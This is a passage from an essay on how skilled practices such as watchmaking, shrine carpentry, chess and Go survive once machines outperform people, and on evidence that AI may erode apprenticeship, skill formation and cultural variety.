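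Raffaelli attributes much of this to a change in what people thought a watch was for. Makers had sold it as a precision instrument, but they came to present it as a fashion accessory and then as a luxury. Cheap quartz watches also helped. Nicolas Hayek, whose company made the plastic Swatch, insisted that the Swiss should never abandon the bottom of the market. Jean-Claude Biver, who had championed traditional craftsmanship during the crisis, said in the late 1990s that quartz watches had saved the industry.

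Watchmaking skills survived better than the standard of accuracy that gave them their purpose. From 1907, Swiss pocket watches won first prize every year in accuracy competitions at Kew, near London. People who mainly want to know the time now look at a phone. Watchmakers still regulate their movements carefully, but much of what connoisseurs admire is hand finishing, such as polished bevels on tiny steel parts. The case once hid this work, as walls hid Crawford's neat wiring, but many makers now fit a glass back so that the owner can see it.

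Raffaelli's study follows an industry that recovered, so it can't show how often the same strategy fails. The strategy may also not suit most crafts, since few make products that rich people can wear as status symbols.

### Rebuilding on a schedule

At Ise in central Japan, carpenters rebuild the main buildings of the country's most important Shinto shrine every twenty years, on an empty plot beside the old ones. They first did so in 690 and completed the sixty-second rebuilding in 2013. The old buildings could stand much longer with repairs. Worshippers need the rebuilding itself more than the new buildings, so a machine that built faster would not remove that need.

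The interval is short enough that a carpenter can help as a beginner, lead the work twenty years later, and advise on it twenty years after that. Materials need even longer planning. In the 1920s the shrine began a two-hundred-year programme to grow its own large cypresses.

Civil wars interrupted the shrine's scheduled rebuilding for more than a century in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, so nobody who restarted it had worked on the previous one. The shrine had records, and carpenters elsewhere in Japan had gone on building in wood, but architectural historians suspect that some details changed. As with the Inuit kayaks, people could resume the practice because related skills had survived nearby.

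The shrine pays for all this largely from donations, and the rebuilding of 2013 cost more than 50 billion yen. The Japanese state helps support other crafts. Under a law of 1950, revised in 1954, it lists important techniques and names people who have mastered them, popularly known as Living National Treasures. Each receives two million yen a year to help them practise the skill and train successors. The budget covers only 116 individual holders at a time. The money isn't enough to support a workshop, but the title makes the holder's work more valuable to collectors.

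State protection gives officials a say in what counts as the real technique. South Korea's 1962 law required holders to preserve the "original form" of an art, and critics complained that this froze the art. A law that took effect in 2016 replaced this with a requirement to keep the art's typical features, which leaves more room for change. If a craft has to stay exactly as it was, its practitioners can pass on old values but can hardly find new ones or reject those that turn out to be wrong.

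### Britain's Red List

Britain has no equivalent of the Japanese scheme, but the charity Heritage Crafts publishes a Red List that ranks crafts by their chance of reaching the next generation. Heritage Crafts' *Craft skills remain under threat with 20 new additions* (2025) reports that the latest edition assessed 285 crafts and classed 72 as critically endangered, 93 as endangered and 115 as viable. BBC News' *Heritage Crafts* names five crafts that the 2021 edition listed as extinct in Britain, including hand-stitched cricket balls, gold beating and mouth-blown flat glass.

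The share of listed crafts that are critically endangered rose from one in ten in 2017 to one in four in 2025. The first list, in 2017, covered 169 crafts, of which 17 were critically endangered, according to EXARC, a society for experimental archaeology. Some of the increase may come from changes to the list, because the charity behind the list keeps adding crafts and may be quicker to add those it is worried about. But the number of critically endangered crafts also rose, from 62 in 2023 to 72 in 2025, according to *Heritage Crafts Red List of Endangered Crafts 2025 published* (IHBC, 2025).

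A craft may depend on one person. *The HCA Red List of Endangered Crafts* (Heritage Crafts Association, 2019) moved paper mould making to the extinct category after its last practitioner, Ron MacDonald, died in 2017. The same edition took sieve and riddle making off the extinct list because someone had revived it. A craft that dies out in one country can also survive in another. British gold beating suffered from cheaper imports, mostly from China, so a determined British learner could presumably still find a teacher abroad.

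### Chess after the machines

Chess is MacIntyre's favourite example of a practice, and machines have been better at it than people for two decades. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and about ten years later a program on an ordinary computer could beat anyone.

More people seem to play chess than ever. Chess.com reached 100 million members in December 2022 and more than 200 million in 2025, though these are registered accounts and many are inactive. The pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* also brought in many beginners. Still, chess programs clearly didn't put people off. The programs have their own championships, where they play at a higher standard than any grandmaster but attract a tiny fraction of the audience. Spectators evidently want to watch people who can get tired, nervous or overconfident.

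Chess had an advantage over joinery because nobody ever needed its products. A furniture maker whose customers switch to machine-made tables loses income, while a club player whose phone can beat the world champion loses nothing practical. Chess therefore shows that people will keep up a practice after machines surpass them, but it is much weaker evidence about what they do when customers stop buying their work.

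Machines did take over some of the authority over standards, because programs can judge moves better than any player. A beginner watching a broadcast can tell from a program's score that a grandmaster has blundered, without understanding why. Players also memorise long sequences of opening moves that programs have checked. But players still decide which game is worth playing. Partly to escape memorising openings, some leading players have turned to Fischer random chess, also called Freestyle, in which officials shuffle the pieces on the back row before the game. The international federation, FIDE, has recognised a world championship in it since 2019, and Magnus Carlsen helped to launch a professional tour in 2025.

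Programs have made cheating easier too. The child in MacIntyre's story would now need only a phone to win the candy. Chess.com closes tens of thousands of accounts a month for breaking its fair play rules, so evidently many people get their ratings without choosing their own moves.

### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a system built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, by four games to one. Many had thought the board game too subtle for computers. Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36, and told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated".

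In 2024 Lee told the *New York Times* that losing to AI had meant his "entire world was collapsing" and that he could no longer enjoy the game. He has also said that he learned Go as an art, a work that two players make together, and that studying with AI is more like consulting an answer sheet. His retirement may have had other causes too, since he was past his best and had quarrelled with the Korean players' association. But his complaint is about losing an internal good, not money or applause, which he could still have earned from Go.

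Most Go professionals kept playing after AlphaGo, and their play improved. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. It used a strong Go program to estimate each move's quality, and counted a move as novel if it led to a sequence that had not appeared earlier in the records. After AlphaGo, players made better moves and played novel ones more often, and the novel moves were more likely to be good.

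AI gave Go professionals new moves to copy and also corrected some of their beliefs. For generations, teachers had told pupils not to invade a corner at the 3-3 point early in the game, since this gave the opponent too much influence elsewhere. Programs did it constantly and won, and professionals soon followed. Even the best human players had shared the mistake until programs that weren't bound by the tradition exposed it.

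This result is compatible with Lee's complaint, because Shin and colleagues measured quality by a program's estimate of the chance of winning, which doesn't capture whether a game was beautiful or whether the players enjoyed finding the move. A player who learns a brilliant new opening from a program adds to the novelty in the data but may not feel they have discovered anything. Go players faced this problem about ten years before mathematicians did.

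AI may also have made strong teaching easier to get. Ambitious Korean children used to need a place at one of a few academies, mostly in Seoul, whereas anyone with a decent computer can now use AI to check their games. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament. She had been the leading woman in Korea since before AlphaGo, so AI can't fully explain her success.

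Fewer people now play Go in some of its old strongholds. Japan had more than ten million players in the early 1980s and fewer than two million by the early 2020s, according to leisure surveys. In 2024 Myongji University, near Seoul, decided to close the world's only university department of Go studies. But most of the Japanese decline came before 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Machines overtook people in both chess and Go, yet chess grew while Go shrank in Japan, so a machine's superiority seems to have little effect on how many people play. Competition from other pastimes probably matters more.

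### What kept these practices going

| Practice | Who pays or watches | How people learn | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss mechanical watches | Buyers of luxury goods | Firms and watchmaking schools | Watchmakers, brands and collectors |
| Ise shrine carpentry | Worshippers and other donors | Successive rebuildings | The shrine and its carpenters |
| Crafts with Living National Treasures | The state and collectors | Named masters train successors | Officials and expert advisers |
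| Chess and Go | Players, fans and sponsors | Clubs, academies and software | Programs judge moves, and people set the rules |

A craft doesn't seem to need many practitioners to survive, though numbers help. A few families of potters or a single workshop can keep a hard skill alive for a century if learners spend years beside someone good. Having more makers reduces the risk of losing them all, which can happen to a craft with only three in a bad winter. It also makes it more likely that somebody will improve the craft, which is the part of Henrich's model that applies best to modern practices.

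A break in teaching is more dangerous. A practice can survive a break longer than a working life, as at Ise, but only if people nearby still have related skills. A country that wants to be able to revive a craft could therefore pay a few people in different places to practise it, which would cost much less than supporting a whole industry.

To survive once nobody needs its products, a practice also needs patrons who want the work done by people. Worshippers, collectors and chess fans want this for different reasons, and each kind of patron changes what practitioners are rewarded for. Swiss watchmakers gained customers who care about prestige. Folk-craft enthusiasts admired the village of Onta, and its potters became more self-conscious as they gained customers who wanted to see unselfconscious villagers. Such patrons can keep a practice alive while its members gradually come to value what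 sells.

A practice has some protection against being replaced by an easier, prettier version if someone has authority over its standards. FIDE can approve a new form of chess because players accept it as a judge of what chess is. A craft judged only by its buyers has nobody with that authority. But insiders can also keep a bad standard for too long, as Go teachers did with the 3-3 point, so a practice benefits from critics whom insiders can't silence.

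### Beyond the people who take part

Most of the crafts on Britain's Red List have too few makers to influence many people directly. Living near a practice may not be enough to pick up the attitudes that go with it, since women who lived among fishermen in the fishing villages of Bahia didn't share the men's attitudes to competition or giving. Ise handles this problem unusually well because townspeople take part in the rebuilding. They haul timber through the streets beforehand and later carry white pebbles to cover the ground around the new buildings. They don't learn carpentry, but they contribute to work that their grandchildren will have to repeat.

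Many people play chess, but it is uncertain how much they gain from it beyond the game itself. In a trial in England, John Jerrim and colleagues (2016) assigned schools at random to give ten-year-olds thirty hours of chess lessons. A year later, the children did no better in mathematics than those in other schools. The trial measured test scores rather than values, and thirty hours is too short to count as a slow practice. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that what people learn in a game will carry over to the rest of their lives.

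Even a thriving practice loses one kind of influence when nobody needs its products. Merchants in 1800 had to put up with weavers who took Mondays off, because they couldn't get cloth any other way. Today, nobody has to adjust to the habits of chess players or watchmakers to eat, dress or know the time. Chess players and watchmakers can still influence people by example, but only those who choose to pay attention. The match against AlphaGo ended Lee Sedol's enjoyment of Go, but it may also have had the largest audience in the game's history. DeepMind estimated that more than 200 million people watched.

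## Is AI displacing apprenticeship and experiment?

The number theorist Jacob Tsimerman has stopped taking graduate students. According to *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Koberda, 2026), his reason is that a student who begins a conventional research project now may be preparing for a career that won't exist in recognizable form. Lee Sedol gave up Go after a machine had already beaten him, but Tsimerman's would-be students have lost a potential adviser because of what he expects machines to do next.

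Once people expect a machine to take over a task, firms have less reason to train anyone for it, and learners have less reason to spend years on it. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls the decision not to invest in these skills "anticipatory disinvestment". Firms and learners put their money and time into AI instead, which makes the automation they expected come sooner.

### Why beginners lose their work first

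Beginners in most skilled jobs learn on small tasks. A new programmer fixes minor bugs, a junior lawyer summarises documents and a trainee doctor writes up notes. These tasks are short, easy to describe and easy for someone senior to check, which makes them suitable for beginners but also easy to give to AI.

The small tasks also help pay for the training. A modern firm, like a guild master with a new apprentice, puts up with slow juniors because it expects to recover the loss later. If software does the small tasks for less, the firm has to pay for the training without needing the work juniors do in return.

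A firm might stop training juniors even while it thinks their job will probably survive. Suppose that training a junior costs £60,000 more than the junior's work is worth, and that the firm gains £100,000 from them afterwards if people still do the job. Training pays only if the firm puts the job's chance of surviving above 60 per cent, so a firm that puts it at 55 per cent will stop. If many firms do this and the job does survive, they will all run short of experienced people at once. Some may foresee the shortage and continue training, but they can't be sure that the people they train will stay.

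### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

American payroll records fit this account. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, follow millions of workers through June 2026 and find no widespread job losses. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI is 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. A year earlier, the shortfall for young workers was 15 per cent, according to the AI vendor IntuitionLabs.

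Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence descriptive, not causal. IntuitionLabs cites researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who looked at job advertisements and found it hard to blame AI for the slowdown in entry-level hiring. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when American interest rates were rising fast and technology firms were cutting back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. Those conditions could explain how the gap began, but they explain less well why it kept widening into 2026, well after interest rates had peaked. The figure also compares two groups, so it would grow if hiring picked up in less exposed work, even if the exposed firms changed nothing.

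Payroll records can't show what young people learn in the jobs they do get. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, which sells AI tools. Forty-five per cent described doing familiar work faster, and 36.9 per cent described doing work that had previously been beyond them. The developers learned new skills with AI and wrote down their tacit knowledge as instructions and standards for it to follow.

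A senior programmer who once explained to a junior why a piece of code was bad may now write that explanation for an AI agent. Writing it down preserves the standard and may even make it clearer. But in the organ shop Crawford describes, the learner picked up a standard by watching a mentor's face, and a file of instructions gives a beginner much less to learn from.

### Losing a skill and never learning it

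AI may cause trained people to lose a skill (deskilling) or keep learners from ever acquiring it (never-skilling). *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adds "mis-skilling", in which clinicians adopt an AI system's mistakes.

If slow work forms values, never-skilling is a more serious risk than deskilling. A doctor who loses a skill after thirty years has already spent those years among colleagues with high standards. She may keep the values they taught her, much as the rice farmers at Lianhu kept their attitudes through a year without rice. A doctor who never learns the skill may miss that education altogether. The best-known medical evidence, however, is about deskilling.

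Some evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI detectors at the end of 2021. The detectors ran only on some days, so doctors who were used to them still did some examinations without them. In the three months before AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without AI. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

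Busier clinics or different patients may explain part of the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many examinations as before. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. With the detector on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which was still below their old rate without it, though that difference could be due to chance. If doctors had merely come to rely on the detector, they should have done at least as well as before when it was working.

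*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. A later Norwegian trial did not detect this effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report that 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while using it, and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI and 27.2 per cent after its removal. The margin of error leaves room for a small loss of skill, but not for one as large as the Polish estimate.

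The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they had AI. After it was removed they scored 36.3 per cent, which was no real improvement on their first result once Pedersen and colleagues had adjusted for differences among the patients. The trial found neither deskilling nor lasting learning. The lack of learning might be a sign of never-skilling, because doctors at that stage could be expected to improve with another hundred or so examinations. But no similar group trained without AI, so the trial can't show whether AI was the cause.

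*Flight rules for clinical AI*, which draws lessons from aviation, suggests that hospitals should perhaps restrict trainees' access to AI until they have basic competence. This would protect their learning but could leave patients somewhat worse off, since the Norwegian beginners found more polyps with the detector on.

### Learning with the answer on offer

Experiments with programmers provide a cleaner test, because researchers can randomly assign who gets AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study supported by the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required a software library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

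Participants who used the assistant scored about four points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin describe as a difference of 17 per cent, or two grades. They weren't significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Participants without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to recognise them.

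Screen recordings revealed large differences among the people who had the assistant.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code and pasted that in | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then handed everything over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked how the code worked | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
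| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The two people with the best scores let AI write the code, like the four who pasted it in, but they then spent a few more minutes finding out how it worked. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned only the assistant, so we can't conclude that curiosity protects people from the harm. The curious may have been better programmers to begin with. The groups are also tiny, and the assistant ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with agents that do the work without waiting for questions.

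Their pilot studies also suggest that it may be hard to keep AI out of training. On one recruitment platform, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it, and about 25 per cent still did after stricter warnings. Many of these crowd workers were presumably there for the fee, like MacIntyre's child who plays chess for candy. An apprentice who wants to become skilled has a better reason to comply, but beginners often don't have that desire yet.

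Experiments in schools have found similar effects, with some encouraging exceptions. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. In one, secondary-school pupils with unrestricted AI solved more mathematics practice problems, then scored 17 per cent lower than other pupils when they had to work without it. A version that gave hints but not answers largely avoided this harm. In another, students with an AI tutor that left the reasoning to them learned more in less time than students in a lively, well-taught class. But the researchers tested them straight after the lessons, so the advantage may not have lasted.

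The longest trial in the review had less encouraging results. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) spent two years testing Khanmigo, a tutor designed to coach pupils rather than give them answers. Pupils made only small gains, no greater than those from ordinary practice software. Even a tutor that withholds answers can't make pupils think through the problems themselves.

When researchers in a trial with 704 learners told people how they had been using an AI assistant, those people asked it for answers less often and later did better without it. Rewarding people for using less help had no effect. This is only one result, but it suggests that learners respond better to seeing how they use an assistant than to being rewarded for using it less.

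### Skill, jobs and hardly any values

These studies measure skill and employment, but rarely values. Nobody asked the Polish doctors whether they now cared less about thorough examinations, or followed the programmers to see what kind of code they came to admire.

Whether people give up is the closest thing to a measure of values. Richardson and colleagues describe randomised experiments in which 1,222 people did mathematics and reading tasks, some with AI. After one 10 to 15 minute session, those who had used AI solved fewer problems without it than those who hadn't used it. In two of the three experiments, they were also more likely to give up. How long people persist depends partly on what they think is worth the effort, so giving up more often could be the start of a change in values, but it could equally be brief annoyance at losing a useful tool.

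Workers can be less skilled without having worse values. Kohn and Schooler found that people whose work was freer and more complex held more independent views. A 23-year-old who directs several AI agents with little supervision may have a more self-directed job than one who spends a year fixing small bugs for a senior colleague. If so, AI could make some young workers more independent-minded even while it leaves them less skilled. Young people who don't get hired would miss out on both the skill and the independence.

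### Mathematics when proofs are plentiful

Mathematicians have had to face the question early because AI can now solve difficult open problems, as Koberda points out, and their profession has traditionally rewarded solving them. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced it in 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

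A doctoral thesis used to be good evidence of its author's abilities. Koberda argues that anyone who had proved something new and difficult must have had technical skill, persistence and some judgement. That inference no longer holds, because a person with little training can sometimes get research-level mathematics from an AI, though finding a mistake in it may still take years of training.

Students acquired that training mostly by struggling with problems. They checked small details, put lemmas in order, and learned to tell a technical obstacle from a deeper one and an interesting conjecture from a dull one. Koberda admits that much of this was tedious and some of the difficulty wasted time. He therefore distinguishes "productive" from "premature" offloading. Handing a routine calculation to a machine is productive for a mathematician who could judge the result anyway, but premature for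 a student who would have learned to judge it by doing the calculation.

Koberda proposes that students work in two modes. In the independent mode, they work without AI whenever the aim is to build or test an ability that AI would otherwise replace. In the augmented mode, they use it freely, even aggressively. The thesis would still normally contain an original contribution, but the student would also explain in it where the ideas came from, which approaches failed, what the machines did and how the student checked their work. Examiners would give more weight to the oral defence. They might change one of a theorem's assumptions and ask what no longer holds, or have the student rebuild part of the argument on the spot. Koberda also discusses a similar plan by David Glickenstein, who would normally keep timed qualifying exams free of AI and set other tasks in which students find and correct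 errors in machine-assisted work.

Koberda wants these reforms to protect technique, and also to keep mathematicians deciding which problems deserve attention and criticising and replacing the ideas they inherit. He accepts that AI may eventually do all this better than people, but thinks people should still do it. One of his reasons is that a society that can obtain correct answers but can't question them has given up part of its self-government. He also thinks that if there were an endless supply of verified theorems and almost nobody understood them, people would lose curiosity, surprise and shared excitement, which in MacIntyre's terms are internal goods of mathematics.

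Koberda recognizes that the plan could make patronage worse, because theorems are easy to count, whereas senior people decide what qualifies as taste and judgement. In 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras without a degree, sent pages of theorems to G. H. Hardy in Cambridge, and Hardy saw that only a first-rate mathematician could have written them. A letter like that would now be weak evidence of its sender's ability. Koberda wants many judges and several kinds of evidence, but this would help students who are already at a university more than outsiders like Ramanujan.

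It is also unclear who would pay, since universities employ mathematicians partly for their results, whereas chess players never had to justify themselves by their output. Koberda thinks departments should see their main task as training mathematicians rather than producing theorems. He makes a good case to mathematicians, but governments and university administrators may need a different argument.

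### What failed experiments teach

Experimental scientists learn much of their trade from equipment that doesn't work. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded from published instructions alone. They needed contact with people who had already built one, and even then they struggled.

When an experiment fails, the sample may be dirty, the instrument may be faulty or the idea may be wrong. A student has to rule these out one at a time, usually while hoping the idea is right. Someone who has done this often enough may start to distrust welcome results as much as unwelcome ones. This habit is a value as well as a skill, because it means caring more about whether a result is true than whether it helps one's career. No study has measured how many students acquire it through lab work, and cases of scientific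 fraud show that some students do not.

Richardson and colleagues argue that intelligence consists of attempting, failing and revising, and that a published paper is only a trace of that process. They cite a study in which students who used a language model for a scientific inquiry made less mental effort and went into less depth. If AI agents run the experiments, a student might see only a list of the ones that worked.

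According to Richardson and colleagues, systems that automate research can propose and rank hypotheses, but only within an objective that a person has given them and by criteria fixed in advance, so people still choose the question. But they also think that a sense of which questions are promising develops slowly through failed attempts. Today's senior scientists acquired that sense in the lab and can use it to direct AI agents. Their successors may have to direct agents without it, which will matter more if AI also steers research towards fewer topics.

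Some failures aren't worth preserving. In the 1980s a graduate student could spend a large part of a doctorate sequencing a single gene by hand. Machines took over that work, and biologists went on to study whole genomes, where they could make new kinds of mistakes. AI agents could also keep better records than people. Scientists rarely publish the approaches they abandon, so other laboratories repeat them. A full log of failures would help a field test its ideas even if no student had experienced them. Science as a whole might then get better at correcting its mistakes while individual scientists get less practice at doing so.

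### What should people keep?

In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) asks what people would still need to learn if AI carried out every task perfectly once they had set the goal. He names five capacities, which are easiest to see in an example. Suppose a hospital uses AI to decide which patients doctors see first.

- **End-setting:** staff and the public can decide whether the system should save the most lives or shorten the longest waits.
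- **Reason-giving:** someone can explain to a patient why she is still waiting, in terms she can question.
- **Contestability:** she or a nurse can challenge the decision and get it changed.
- **Refusal and revision:** the hospital can stop using the system and still treat people.
- **Participation:** junior doctors go on joining the discussions in which colleagues argue over hard cases.

Yao calls the loss of these capacities "capacity dissolution". The work still gets done, perhaps better than before, but people gradually lose the ability to explain, challenge or correct it. He doesn't expect everyone to have all five capacities. A society can spread them among patients, professionals and public bodies, as long as people who need an explanation can reach someone able to give one. This is close to the standard that people should remain able to notice and correct their own mistakes about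 what matters.

Yao assumes part of his conclusion by stipulating that the perfect AI has no rightful authority to choose goals. Someone who would gladly let a wise machine choose them will want an argument for that. He presents the five capacities as a normative proposal, not a validated scale. The proposal is hard to apply because he doesn't identify the work that builds these capacities. A nurse may need to triage fifty patients herself, or a thousand, before she can tell that the system has made a bad choice. Yao suggests adding useful friction, such as making people compare alternatives before they accept a recommendation, but busy staff may learn to click through it.

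Another proposal is to divide the work itself, using MacIntyre's standards of excellence. Some standards are determinate, meaning that a piece of work either meets them or doesn't, as with citation format. Others are indeterminate because people can meet them in countless ways, as with a persuasive argument or a beautiful melody. On this view, AI can safely take over the determinate part of the work, but people should keep the indeterminate part because only that part requires them to weigh options and choose.

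The proposal tests whether people made their own work by hiding the finished piece and asking them to explain the choices that went into it. A student who had AI write an essay would soon be unable to answer. The proposal also requires people to produce the first draft themselves, because someone who edits an AI draft is reacting to choices they didn't make.

The check is good and resembles the oral defence Koberda wants. The sorting rule is less convincing because it gives machines tasks that may do a great deal to form people. Code can be tested by running it, yet the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment seem to have learned most from fixing code that didn't work. Crawford's case for manual work depends on similarly clear standards, such as whether the lights come on. A learner who handed all such tasks to a machine would be left with the choices where mistakes are hardest to recognise.

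Koberda's idea of premature offloading avoids this problem because it depends on how much the person doing the task has already learned from it. An endoscopist who has done 2,000 examinations could leave the detector on, while a trainee could look for the polyp first and then switch the detector on to see what he had missed.

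## Does AI reduce the variety of ideas and values a culture can choose from?

Someone who never serves an apprenticeship can still learn values from songs, books, arguments and friends. But people can only adopt a value that somebody has already tried. Irish pipe makers could not have come to prefer openness if they had all kept locking their workshop doors. If AI makes what people hear, read and say more alike, even a society that chooses its values well may have fewer to choose from.

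If AI makes people less likely to try unusual ways of life, a small society is more likely than a large one to lose them entirely. Suppose each of 100 villagers has a 1 per cent chance of trying some unusual way of life. The chance that at least one of them does is about 63 per cent. If they all take advice from the same AI, and it cuts each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, that falls to about 10 per cent. In a country of ten million, even the lower figure leaves about 10,000 people trying it. A large society can therefore become much more uniform on average and still have people who live differently, so the danger is more that nobody else hears about them.

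Subramanyam Sahoo's *Memetic Capture* describes three ways AI could displace people from culture. AI can make songs and stories, select which ones people come across, and replace the people they talk to about what matters. The paper offers little data on the second and third, but other researchers have tested parts of all three.

### Songs that hardly anyone plays

*AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the streaming company Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of everything it receives on peak days. Yet these tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85 per cent of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If that is still true, genuine plays of AI music could be as low as 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams.

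AI produces much of the music but gets only a small share of the listening. This is probably not because listeners can hear the difference. In a survey of 9,000 people that Deezer commissioned, 97 per cent failed a blind test in which they had to tell two AI songs from a human one. Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations and playlists, so this policy must account for some of the low share, which might be very different on a service that promoted the same tracks. Deezer also sells its detection software to other companies, which gives it a reason to draw attention to the amount of AI music.

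### How alike are the things AI makes?

If AI does win an audience, the variety of its work will matter more. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 language models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for one-word answers to 96 requests such as "Name a tree". Of the trees the models named, 95 per cent were oaks, whereas 31 per cent of people in an earlier American study thought of oak first. Across the 20 categories that both studies covered, the most common answer made up on average 69 per cent of the models' replies and 36 per cent of people's. When the models could pick any word, they picked "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time.

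The people in this comparison were American students in about 2004, and a broader group would probably have given more varied answers. In one category, countries, the students' answers varied less than the models'. Two-thirds of the students named the United States, while the models' answers were spread over Japan, France, Canada and others.

Later versions of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen gave more conventional answers than earlier versions, but several of Anthropic's fifth-generation Claude models gave less conventional ones. Parikh also found that, in open models whose developers publish intermediate versions, the biggest shift towards common answers came when developers first trained the raw model on examples of good replies. This suggests that developers could make models more varied.

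Longer answers are a better test than one-word answers of whether AI narrows the ways of life people can choose from, but they are harder to compare. A widely cited 2025 paper claimed that models had become an "Artificial Hivemind". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined its evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the answers included a river. But they also found that the original paper's test for sameness was too lenient. It counted between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas as alike, because they responded to the same request. Some excess sameness remained after they allowed for this.

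The 2025 paper had no human answers for comparison, but *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) includes some in several languages. Answers from different models scored 0.750 for similarity and answers from different people scored 0.657, on a scale where texts that mean almost the same thing score close to 1. Models' answers seem more alike than people's, though the difference is smaller than the word "hivemind" suggests.

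Schaeffer and colleagues found that suitable prompts reliably made answers more varied. But when Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44 per cent of the answers were durian, even though the models named 12 fruits instead of the 4 they had named before. People who each ask for something unusual may therefore all get the same answer.

### The lighthouse and the library

The best-known warning came from one experiment with pictures. *AI-Induced Cultural Stagnation Is No Longer Speculation*, an essay by the computer scientist Ahmed Elgammal reprinted on Naked Capitalism, presents the experiment as a sign that culture is already stagnating. Similar reports appeared elsewhere in January 2026.

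*Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) describes an experiment in which one AI model drew a picture from a text and another described the picture. The first model then drew a new picture from that description, and so on for 100 rounds. One loop began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, passed through a library and ended in a luxurious red room. The results of 700 loops with very different starting texts fell into 12 groups, such as lighthouses, cathedrals and palace interiors.

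This is a version of the telephone game, in which people also lose detail. Hintze and colleagues cite experiments in which chains of people retold a story until it matched what they expected to hear. They did not put people through the same 100 rounds, so the result can't show how much worse machines are. Their image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, is also old by now. The most important limitation is that no person took part in the loops. Somebody who wanted a picture of a worried prime minister would have stopped at the first good one. The experiment is evidence of what these systems do without human involvement, but it doesn't establish how they affect culture.

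Newer systems show a milder form of the same tendency. *ACVA-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-Image-2 repeatedly drew rings and hearts for marriage, and open arms or released birds for freedom, although other models depicted both differently. Marriage and freedom are more closely tied to values than lighthouses are. Someone who saw marriage depicted only as rings and hearts would be slower to imagine it as two people running a farm.

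Most AI-assisted work still involves a person, and experiments from before 2025 found some sameness there too. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises several of them. Padmakumar and He found that people who wrote essays with a model produced less varied essays, as a group, than people who wrote alone. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from AI improved individual stories but made them more alike. Each writer had a good reason to accept the help, but the loss of variety was visible only to someone who compared all the stories.

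### Who picks what people see?

Recommendation systems have been selecting music and news for well over a decade, so researchers have had longer to study the second route. *Memetic Capture* claims that these systems have radicalised political debate and shifted elections. The best experiments have found smaller effects. During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users with posts in chronological order. After three months, those users had seen noticeably different material, but their political attitudes had not measurably changed. Because the experiment was short and everyone around them still had the ranked feed, it can't show what ten years of ranked feeds did to a whole country.

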